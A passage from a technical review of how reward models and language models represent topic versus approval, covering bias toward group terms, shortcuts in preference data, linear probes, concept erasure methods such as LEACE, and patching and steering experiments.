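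Many tokens scored badly under both prompts, and fragments of code were common among the lowest. A few tokens scored well under both, including "depends", "impossible" and "subjective". A high or low value of $a$ is not a fault in itself, because "depends" is a defensible answer to either question and a code fragment doesn't answer either.

The advantage of common words is harder to justify, because it appears under both positive and negative prompts and word frequency has little to do with whether an answer is right. Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the underlying language model, which was originally trained to predict likely words.

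### Terms for groups of people

The low scores that some models give to words for minority groups have two possible explanations. A model might treat the group as a bad thing, in which case the word should score high as an answer to "worst". Or it might penalise any mention of the group, in which case the word should score low under both prompts.

The appendix to the 2025 study ranks tokens by the sum and by the difference of their "best" and "worst" scores, which gives the same order as ranking them by $a$ and $v$. In four of the ten models, the twenty tokens with the lowest sums include several group terms. The smallest model has 14, among them "Jews", "Africans", "Asians" and "Hispanics". This pattern is weak or absent in the other six models, where the tokens with the lowest sums are mostly code, profanity or scattered foreign words.

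The lowest differences instead belong to words such as "war", "cancer", "abuse" and "genocide", and no model has a group term among its lowest twenty. This fits a penalty on the topic better than negative valence attached to the group. Majority groups receive the penalty too. "Whites" and "Germans" are among the smallest model's lowest sums, and "Caucasian" is among those of a much larger model.

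An automated search for the lowest-scoring short answers, run on the smallest model, gave a consistent result. It swapped tokens step by step to lower the score. For both "greatest" and "worst", it reached a two-token answer consisting of a code fragment followed by "Jews", with scores of −11.2 and −11.9.

A low score under "worst" is correct, because naming an ethnic group as the worst thing ever is hateful and a model trained for harmlessness should reject it. Naming one as the greatest thing ever arguably deserves a low score too, for a different reason. The low scores could therefore reflect two sensible judgements rather than one crude penalty on the terms. However, the terms rank below most of the vocabulary, including a great deal of meaningless text, which counts against that explanation. A cleaner test would use prompts that the group term correctly answers, such as a question about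 who celebrates Passover.

People rank these terms higher than the models do. Christian and colleagues compared the models with EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Visitors' 1.8 million choices placed "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, while its average rank across the models was 6,591st. "Sex" ranked about 70th on the site and 2,023rd across the models. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, and the comparison used only a positive prompt, so it shows that the models undervalue these topics but not why.

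A similar effect appears in models that score images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compares images for the same prompt that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. The models scored images of White people higher whether the prompt was positive or negative. This looks like a topic effect because the preference doesn't reverse for negative prompts, although the images were not perfectly matched in other respects.

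*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scores identical responses under prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute. One widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. If the increase is the same for every response to a prompt, it has no effect on training that compares responses to that prompt. But the model also gives higher scores to responses tailored to the demographic attribute in the prompt. This matters more, because a chatbot trained on those scores would learn to answer different groups differently.

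*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) avoids the problem of constants by varying the response. It adds a short phrase such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of an otherwise unchanged response and checks whether the model's preference shifts.

### Value words that reverse and value words that don't

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested which preferences of the same ten models depend on the question. It replaced the three prompts with 54, half asking for something good and half for something bad, such as "the best thing of all time" and "the most terrible thing in the world". The answers came from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One lists words for *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", and for *communion*, such as "love" and "friends". The other covers five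 moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

For each theme, they compared how highly the Llama-based and Gemma-based models ranked its words:

| Theme | Ranked higher under positive prompts by | Ranked higher under negative prompts by | Reverses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agency | Llama-based models | Gemma-based models | yes |
| communion | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models | yes |
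| care | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models | yes |
| authority | Llama-based models | Llama-based models | no |
| loyalty | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models | no |
| sanctity | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models | no |
| fairness | Llama-based models | no clear difference | unclear |

In the earlier formula, a difference in $v$ changes sign between the two kinds of prompt, while a difference in $a$ keeps the same sign. The agency and communion results therefore look like differences in approval. Llama-based models score "success" relatively high as a good thing and relatively low as a bad thing. The loyalty result looks like a topic effect, since Gemma-based models rank loyalty words relatively high even in response to prompts for something terrible.

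This compares two families of models, so it doesn't establish that either family favours loyalty words in absolute terms. A preference for words that are common in one family's training text would also not reverse. Using 54 wordings makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular phrasing, but they all ask for a one-word superlative, which few chatbot users ever do.

An awkward prompt can make a model seem unable to make a distinction that it can make. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five response-scoring models on pairs of scenarios from a utilitarian ethics dataset. The models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 when each scenario appeared as the response to the same yes-or-no question, and between 0.693 and 0.787 when the instruction matched the task.

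Christian and colleagues traced the agency and communion difference to the language models from which the reward models started. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same reversing pattern in the probabilities they assigned to the words, both before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a language model to follow requests. To find the largest differences between two language models without choosing words in advance, they gave each token the score

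$$\tfrac12 (p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is its probability as an answer in one model and $q$ its probability in the other. A token that goes from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.35. One that goes from a trillionth to a billionth scores almost nothing, despite its thousandfold increase, because neither model would ever produce it. In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of all and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried.

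They then trained new reward models from both starting points on identical human comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in agency and communion narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. Across runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data gave a smaller gap, and a substantial reduction took roughly 100,000. But a model that started from Qwen, Alibaba's language model, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap with the Llama model persisted at the largest data size.

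Two existing reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and this method may also preserve the model's biases. If different networks are later found to share a structure, they may have inherited it from their language models rather than converged on it.

These training runs tracked agency and communion, the themes that reverse, so they don't show whether more preference data would also remove the differences over authority, loyalty and sanctity, where the evidence points to a topic effect.

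### Shortcuts in the preference data

Some topic effects may come from the comparisons themselves. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for surface patterns that predict a label. A language model reads examples and proposes patterns as small programs, such as a check for more than 300 words. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that also predict the label in held-out data. Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests reward models on preferred and rejected responses. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the stated outcome with and without the pattern.

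| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | personal-information prompt with a refusal phrase | chosen | 161 |
| Safety | apologetic words | chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | section headers | chosen | 2.8 |
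| Ties | names of Harry Potter houses | chosen | 3.6 |
| Ties | much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.0 |

In a sixth part, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived the tests.

A high odds ratio doesn't make a pattern spurious. Refusing to share someone's personal information is usually right, so the largest ratio in the table may mostly reflect good behaviour. The Harry Potter pattern is the clearest case of a topic that predicts approval. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to noise in the labels, though a question asking for the name of a house would produce the same pattern.

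A pattern in the data also doesn't establish that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on RewardBench 2, but their work on ordinary text classifiers shows that a model may make little use of a strong pattern. They edited each pattern out of a text while preserving its meaning, then measured the change in the classifier's output. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, neither of two classifiers relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0. On film reviews, words such as "excellent" strongly predicted the label, but editing them out changed the classifier's output by less than one percentage point on average.

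In classifiers that detect toxic comments, by contrast, editing out racial or ethnic terms lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 48 percentage points. That figure is an upper limit on the effect of those terms alone, since an edit often removed several patterns at once. It still shows how a network can learn to treat a topic as a sign of disapproval, which Christian and colleagues suspect happened with group terms in reward models. The search is poorly suited to finding such effects in general because, although it can detect particular words, no simple program can identify a topic that writers express in many different ways.

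*DynaCF* (2026) applies the editing approach directly to response-scoring models. It rewrites the preferred response to remove a surface feature such as formatting or tone, keeps the content, and measures how much the response's lead over the rejected one changes. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $y^{\text{cf}}$ the edited version, the change is

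$$\big|\,[R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)] - [R(x,y^{\text{cf}}) - R(x,y^-)]\,\big| = |R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^{\text{cf}})|.$$

The rejected response's score cancels out of this measure. *DynaCF* does use that score in a further check, which records whether the edit makes the preferred response score below the rejected one.

### Different mechanisms behind the same table

Even perfect results on the factorial test don't show how a model produces them. The lookup network described earlier would pass the test on its training comments and fail only on combinations of topic and approval held out of training. Holding combinations out is practical for a small feedback-reading model, but nobody can be sure which combinations are new to a response-scoring model that started from a language model trained on much of the internet.

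Other mechanisms escape even this check. The product of a topic value $t$ and an evaluation value $e$ can also be written as

$$te = \frac{(t+e)^2 - (t-e)^2}{4}.$$

One network could hold the topic $t$ and the evaluation $e$ in separate units and multiply them. Another could hold only $t+e$ and $t-e$, square both, subtract the second square from the first, and divide by 4. With $t=1$ and $e=-4$, the second network computes $(9-25)/4 = -4$, which is also the first network's output. The two networks give the same output for every input, so we cannot distinguish them by comparing their outputs on any set of comments. They differ only when someone changes a unit directly. Raising the evaluation unit by 1 in the first network leaves the topic unchanged, but raising either unit in the second changes both the implied topic and the implied evaluation.

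## Probes that read topic and approval from internal activity

Activations can reveal differences between networks that give identical outputs. A linear probe for approval takes the activations $h$ at one layer and computes

$$P(\text{approval} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An experimenter trains $w$ and $b$ on examples with known labels and leaves the network itself unchanged. The vector $w$ is then the probe's approval direction. A topic probe works the same way, with one weight vector per topic, and picks the topic with the highest value.

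The final layer of a response-scoring model always has one direction that measures the model's approval on every topic, because the linear reward head is already a probe for that approval. This is true however the rest of the network is organised, so probing for approval is more informative at earlier layers. A feedback-reading model outputs one weight per feature and has no such built-in direction.

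### How topic can pass for approval

Suppose topics A and B have the same number of comments, and 90 per cent of those on A are praise while 90 per cent of those on B are criticism. A probe that reads only the topic will classify every comment on A as praise and every comment on B as criticism.

| Test data | Praise among A comments | Praise among B comments | Accuracy of the topic-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
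| similar to the training data | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pairing reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The probe scores 90 per cent on fresh comments from the same source, so the usual check for overfitting doesn't catch the mistake. Collecting more comments from that source doesn't help either. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), which trained probes to find the feedback signal in fine-tuned language models, assumes that only the intended feature will fit the labels in a large and varied enough dataset, but this is true only if the variety breaks the link between topic and approval.

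A probe can score 10 per cent on reversed data even when the activations carry information about approval. Suppose the layer also carries an approval signal that is right 80 per cent of the time on either topic. The best probe for the original data adds up the evidence as log odds, which are $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ for the approval signal and $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for the topic. The topic outweighs the approval signal whenever the two disagree, so the probe still scores 90 per cent on the original data, 50 on balanced data and 10 on reversed data. A new probe trained on balanced data would find the approval signal and score 80 per cent.

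Even a perfect approval signal doesn't guarantee a clean probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature when the right feature alone would classify every example correctly. Four comments are enough to show how:

| Comment | Approval coordinate | Topic coordinate |
|---|---|---|
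| mild praise of A | 1 | 1 |
| strong criticism of A | −3 | 1 |
| strong praise of B | 3 | −1 |
| mild criticism of B | −1 | −1 |

A probe that uses only the approval coordinate classifies all four comments correctly, but the mild comments lie only 1 unit from its decision boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies all four correctly, and every comment lies 1.41 units from its boundary. Training methods that maximise this margin produce the second probe, and logistic regression tends towards it if training runs long enough. However, the second probe would misclassify very mild praise of B as criticism. This happens even though each topic has one favourable and one unfavourable comment, so the comments need to be balanced in strength as well as number.

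### Testing each probe across the other variable

A better test of an approval probe starts with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable comments, similar in strength, on several topics. The experimenter trains the probe on all the topics but one and tests it on the one left out. To test a topic probe, the experimenter trains it on praise and tests it on criticism, then does the reverse.

The four comments from the first section ("pink is good", "pink is bad" and the same for blue) show what this test can detect. A linear probe trained on all four reads approval perfectly from each of the three layers described there. The cross-tests tell them apart:

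| Layer | Approval probe trained on pink, tested on blue | Topic probe trained on praise, tested on criticism |
|---|---|---|
| factored (topic and approval in separate places) | 100% | 100% |
| lookup (one unit per complete comment) | 50% | 50% |
| final weights only | 50% | 0% |

In the lookup layer, the pink probe reads two units that are both inactive when the comment is about blue, so they give it no basis for a prediction. In the layer of final weights, a topic probe trained on praise learns to predict "pink" when the pink weight is larger than the blue one. "Pink is bad" gives a pink weight of −1 and a blue weight of 0, so the probe incorrectly predicts "blue".

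A feature that tracks only valence, meaning how pleasant the words are, would also pass the approval test, because valence doesn't depend on the topic. The test comments should therefore include some where valence and approval differ, such as "You should have gone left", which disapproves in neutral words. For a response-scoring model, the experimenter can keep the answer "cruelty" and change the question from the best thing to the worst.

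Experimenters can also compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If the model separates approval from topic, approval directions learned from different topics should be similar. A cosine near 0 between the approval and topic directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Stretching the activation space along one axis also changes the angles without changing what a linear probe can read. Accuracy on held-out topics depends less on these geometric details.

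### Erasing one variable and looking for the other

If topic and approval are separate, it should be possible to erase one from the activations and still read the other. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an erasure method called *iterative nullspace projection*. It trains a probe, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. In tests on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small nonlinear network still reached 85 per cent, because the method hides information only from linear probes.

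The method can also destroy the variable it was meant to preserve. With the four comments in the table of coordinates, the first probe weights approval and topic equally, so deleting its direction leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, which is 0 for both mild comments, −4 for strong criticism of A and 4 for strong praise of B. The mild comments on A and B become identical, although strong praise can still be told apart from strong criticism. A second round deletes everything. The experimenter would conclude that topic depends on approval, even though the two had separate coordinates from the start. In experiments on text classifiers, Kumar, Tan and Sharma found that the method removed more of the other variable as the correlation between the two grew, until the classifier was guessing at random.

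*LEACE* (2023) gives a more precise method. It rests on a proof that a linear probe trained with a standard loss can do no better than a constant answer exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. The method therefore only has to make the averages equal, and it does so with the smallest possible change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that varies with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. On the four comments, LEACE removes approval completely and leaves each comment's topic intact.

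LEACE has trouble with unbalanced data, however. Let the activations hold approval $s$ and topic $t$ in separate coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and let the comments follow the 90-to-10 pattern. Erasing approval with LEACE leaves the single number $t - 0.8s$:

| | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Topic B | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The average over all praise is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-1.8) = 0$, and the average over all criticism is also 0, so the erasure has made the two averages equal, as intended. But within topic A, a threshold at 1 still separates praise from criticism without error.

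He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is unavoidable. When two labels are associated, no erasure can hide one of them from linear probes both overall and within each class of the other, unless it also removes every linear trace of the other. They tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four, the erased attribute was still readable within classes after LEACE. They propose erasing within each class instead. In the example, either this method or balancing the data first would leave exactly $t$, the topic.

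### Controls on the probe and the text

A probe gets the right answers during training, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the network's solution. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They called the gap between real and random accuracy *selectivity*, and measured it on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, with parts of speech as the real task:

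| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe's extra 0.1 points may reflect its greater ability to memorise.

Random labels work best as a control when they preserve the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was an activation's position in the text, so one control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. A similar control for approval would shuffle the praise and criticism labels within each topic. In the 90-to-10 data, a probe trained on these shuffled labels would still score about 90 per cent by reading the topic. Only accuracy above that figure would be evidence that the probe trained on the real labels reads approval.

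*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving each word one fixed label, because in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probed network was itself random, so a control score depends on the network's activations as well as the probe's capacity.

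The untrained network in that experiment is also a useful baseline, an idea Hewitt and Liang credit to Zhang and Bowman (2018). A network with random weights still passes on information about which words are in the text, so a probe can learn from examples that "awful" means criticism. For a reward model, a second baseline is the language model it was trained from. If a probe can read approval equally well from that model, reward training can't be what made approval readable.

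None of these controls shows that the network uses what a probe reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that did or did not require a given linguistic property and found that probes recovered it about equally well either way. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties from BERT, a language model that fills in words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word:

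| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction before | After erasure | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes read both properties well, but only the first mattered to the prediction. The random-direction column is essential because deleting that many directions does much of the damage, even when they are chosen at random. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletions hurt the model more than that method did in two out of three cases. Random deletions never hurt the model more than LEACE did.

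### Good reasoning or finished answers

The simplest baseline is a classifier trained on the text alone. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how much this baseline can change the interpretation of a result. They used a public collection of problem solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 solutions with rewards of at least 2 "good reasoning" and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 "bad reasoning". They then ran the texts through Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on its activations. They used the rewards only to label the data, so the study provides no direct evidence about the inside of a reward model.

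Nagilla and colleagues measured how well the features separated good reasoning from bad using the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The full set of features scored 0.005. The score was 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and mapped those into a low-dimensional plot. Choosing features because they separate the groups and then measuring the separation on the same data is bound to raise the score.

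They next tried to tell the groups apart without using activations. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good solution scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Classifier input | AUC |
|---|---|
| words and phrases, held-out test | 0.75 |
| words and phrases, cross-validated | 0.83 |
| the same without digits or answer-format cues | 0.83 |
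| length, finished reasoning section and boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| length only | 0.60 |

A boxed final answer appeared in 99 per cent of good solutions and 69 per cent of bad ones, so its presence alone separates the two with an AUC of 0.65. All the good solutions closed their reasoning section, compared with 83 per cent of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the split largely reflects whether the solution is complete.

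They also tried an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text from the same model. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and its 50 most different features gave a silhouette score of 0.02. The apparent clusters depended on training the autoencoder on the same data it was supposed to explain.

The evidence that surface text can explain the split is stronger than the evidence that completeness in particular can explain it. Removing the answer-format cues barely affected the word-based classifier, and the AUC of 0.70 for the three structural cues has an uncertainty of 0.20. Nagilla and colleagues don't report an AUC for the autoencoder's features, so we can't tell whether the activations added any information beyond the text.

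Probes on reward models need similar baselines. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of human comparisons to see what the models learned from each pair. In a dataset with responses from 21 chatbots, the strongest predictor of the reward models' behaviour was which chatbot had written a response. The reward models also relied too heavily on response length when scoring unseen pairs. A probe for approval in such a model might instead be detecting authorship or length.

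### Sentiment directions in language models

Most probe evidence on valence comes from general language models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. They built film reviews from a template, each with either two positive words or two negative ones. They then looked for a sentiment direction using five methods, including logistic regression and subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

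The sentiment direction reflects more than whether individual words are positive or negative. In a set of 27 negated phrases such as "don't doubt it", the sentiment reading at the negated word reversed between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the method. In patching experiments, directions from the template reviews also worked on real reviews, most strongly in the middle layers.

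However, these reviews can't separate topic from approval, because they are all about films and a reviewer who uses pleasant words nearly always approves of the film.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, came closer to the cross-topic test. They took 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, and wrote each with a good and a bad outcome in four tones and for four audiences, making 3,536 texts. For each pair, they subtracted the bad-outcome text's activations from the good-outcome text's. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a sentiment direction, then tested it on 33 held-out events.

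In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference on the new events had a cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with the training direction. But the direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical individual difference. Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever is particular to one event. If a shared direction makes up a share $q$ of each difference and the rest is unrelated from event to event, the average over $n$ events has an expected cosine of roughly

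$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{q + (1-q)/n}}$$

with that direction. For $q = 0.19$ and $n = 33$, this is 0.94. Nearly parallel averages are therefore compatible with individual representations of good and bad outcomes that are mostly specific to the text.

After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone and the intended audience from what remained of the differences more often than with shuffled labels. The models thus represent the contrast between good and bad slightly differently in formal and casual texts. This is evidence about the valence of events, since nobody in the texts is judging a response or teaching an agent.

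*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed sentiment and topic in four diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. In one of them, Dream, sentiment accuracy peaked at 98.2 per cent in layer 17 and topic accuracy at 95.3 per cent in layer 23. Both are therefore easy to read from the same network, but these separate accuracies don't show that a sentiment probe would work on a new topic, or a topic probe when the sentiment changes.

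### Signals of value and preference

Some researchers have looked for signals closer to a reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict a language model's *value*, meaning the chance that it will go on to answer correctly:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s\,],$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $r$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They found that fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers in a layer were enough for the prediction, and named these "value neurons". They gave the name "dopamine neurons" to another small set that tracks changes in this chance from one paragraph to the next.

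Value in this sense differs from approval, because a model can represent a high chance of answering a question correctly without evaluating anything the question mentions. The probe also reads the activations before the model starts answering, so it may largely be measuring how hard the question is.

A simple text baseline supports that suspicion. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons predicted success with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length. On one model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better on both sets, with 0.77 against 0.71 on mathematics and 0.65 against 0.63 on science. The value neurons also had an advantage, because their figures use whichever number of neurons worked best.

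Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero, which cut a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0, depending on the layer. Doing the same to random neurons left it at about 75. They compared different kinds of task in only one layer, where accuracy at recalling facts changed by less than 4 points. The value neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but these results don't establish that they represent value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

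Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, asked whether a language model without reward training represents which of two replies a person would prefer. The first version of the paper reported that a linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5 per cent of the time and a nonlinear probe 95.2 per cent. The revised version reports accuracies of about 61 and 65 per cent on held-out pairs.

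The first version also claimed that the model represents preference as a comparison between replies, not as a property of each one. Kirin now points out that a linear probe can't settle this, because

$$w^{\top}(h_A - h_B) = w^{\top}h_A - w^{\top}h_B.$$

Probing the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting one score from the other. Reward models also compare replies this way under the Bradley-Terry formula.

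### Probes on reward models themselves

A literature search found no study that probes a reward model for both topic and approval and tests whether each probe works across the other variable. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, came closest by probing response-scoring models for six qualities of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They kept each model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its last activation, the one that the reward head reads. Among models of the Llama-3.1-8B size, they compared two reward models with the ordinary chat model:

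| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat model | 80.4% | 66.3% | 69.4% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
| GPM reward model | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| QRM reward model | 86.5% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 79.9% | 77.9% |

Most of what the probes can read was already readable in the chat model, and reward training adds 3 to 4 points on average. The largest gain is in harmlessness, where topic is a likely confound. Responses about weapons or drugs are more often harmful than responses about gardening, so a probe could score well by recognising dangerous subjects. A test could include safe answers about dangerous subjects and harmful advice about harmless subjects, then check whether a probe trained on some subjects works on other subjects.

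## Interventions on internal activity

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, experimenters change the activations while the network runs and measure the effect on its output. The experiments below all used general language models. Engineers usually build reward models from such models, so the results are relevant, but reward training may change which internal signals matter. Most of the experiments also study valence, such as whether news is good or bad, rather than approval.

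### Patching, steering and removal

*PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts and three runs. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, saves the Eiffel Tower activations, and runs the Colosseum prompt again with one saved activation copied in. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carries enough information to change the answer. Copying a layer's activations at every position would reproduce the Eiffel Tower run from that layer onwards, so experimenters copy one position at a time to locate the information.

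A whole activation carries topic, valence and much else. Tigges and colleagues therefore introduced *directional patching*, which copies only the component along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ the current activation and $h_s$ the saved one, the three interventions on a direction are:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| directional patching | $h + (v^{\top}h_s - v^{\top}h)\,v$ |
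| steering | $h + \alpha v$ |
| removal | $h - (v^{\top}h)\,v$ |

Steering shows that a direction can move the model. Removal tests whether the model normally relies on it. To see how the two can disagree, suppose a layer holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and the network outputs

$$y = b + \max(0,\ a-2).$$

On ordinary text, $a$ never exceeds 2, so the output depends only on $b$, and setting $a$ to 0 changes nothing. Adding 5 to $a$ for a critical comment raises it from −1 to 4 and flips the output from −1 to 1. Steering along $a$ works because it activates a part of the network that ordinary text never activates.

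*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) studied why language models decline to answer when they lack knowledge, and found that the effects of adding and removing a direction did not always match. In a Llama model, adding a direction was nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it barely reduced declining. A Gemma model showed the opposite pattern. The paper also examines an earlier steering experiment that added a vector about twice as long as the activation, far outside the natural range.

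Removing a signal may have no effect even when the network uses it, because the network may keep a second copy or later layers may rebuild it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model. The behaviour under study fell from 21 cases to 9 in one set of 50 responses and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but left 19 and 23 cases. Without that control, the drop could have come from general damage to the model.

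### Good news, bad news and the flip test

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used patching to test whether language models represent valence separately from topic. He wrote three versions of each of 100 events. For example, one set contains "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected from" in place of "accepted into", and "I just received an email about my PhD program today". He scored the model by comparing the probability that its next word is warm, such as "congratulations" or "wonderful", with the probability of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry".

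For each event, Venkatesh subtracted the neutral version's score from the scores of the good-news and bad-news versions. He counted a flip when the good news scored above the neutral version and the bad news scored below it. The last column below gives the flip rates arithmetically possible given the two accuracies.

| Model | Good news above neutral | Bad news below neutral | Flip rate | Possible range |
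|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 88% | 69% | 67–79% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 92% | 86% | 80% | 78–86% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 84–89% |

Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50 per cent and concludes that the models encode valence as a separable internal variable. That chance level is too high, so the models beat chance by more than the paper claims. A model that responded only to the topic would treat both versions alike and almost never flip. If the two signs were independent coin tosses, the required combination would come up 25 per cent of the time.

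However, the flip rates add little information beyond the two accuracies, because multiplying the accuracies gives 69.5, 79.1 and 84.6 per cent, almost exactly the rates Venkatesh observed.

The larger problem is that a program could pass the flip test just by detecting words. If it added a point for "accepted" and subtracted one for "rejected", its score would flip on every such pair without representing what happened to anyone. Some of the prompts are harder, such as "My biopsy results came back positive and I need further treatment", which is bad news containing the word "positive". A set made up entirely of such cases would be a better test. The flip test also uses the model's ordinary outputs, not patched ones, so it is evidence only of behavioural separation.

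In the patching experiments, Venkatesh copied activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one and recorded the layer where this changed the score most. The effect peaked 14 to 27 per cent of the way through the network for bad news and 53 to 66 per cent for good news. He suggests that words like "rejected" are distinctive enough for early layers to detect, which would fit the word-detector explanation.

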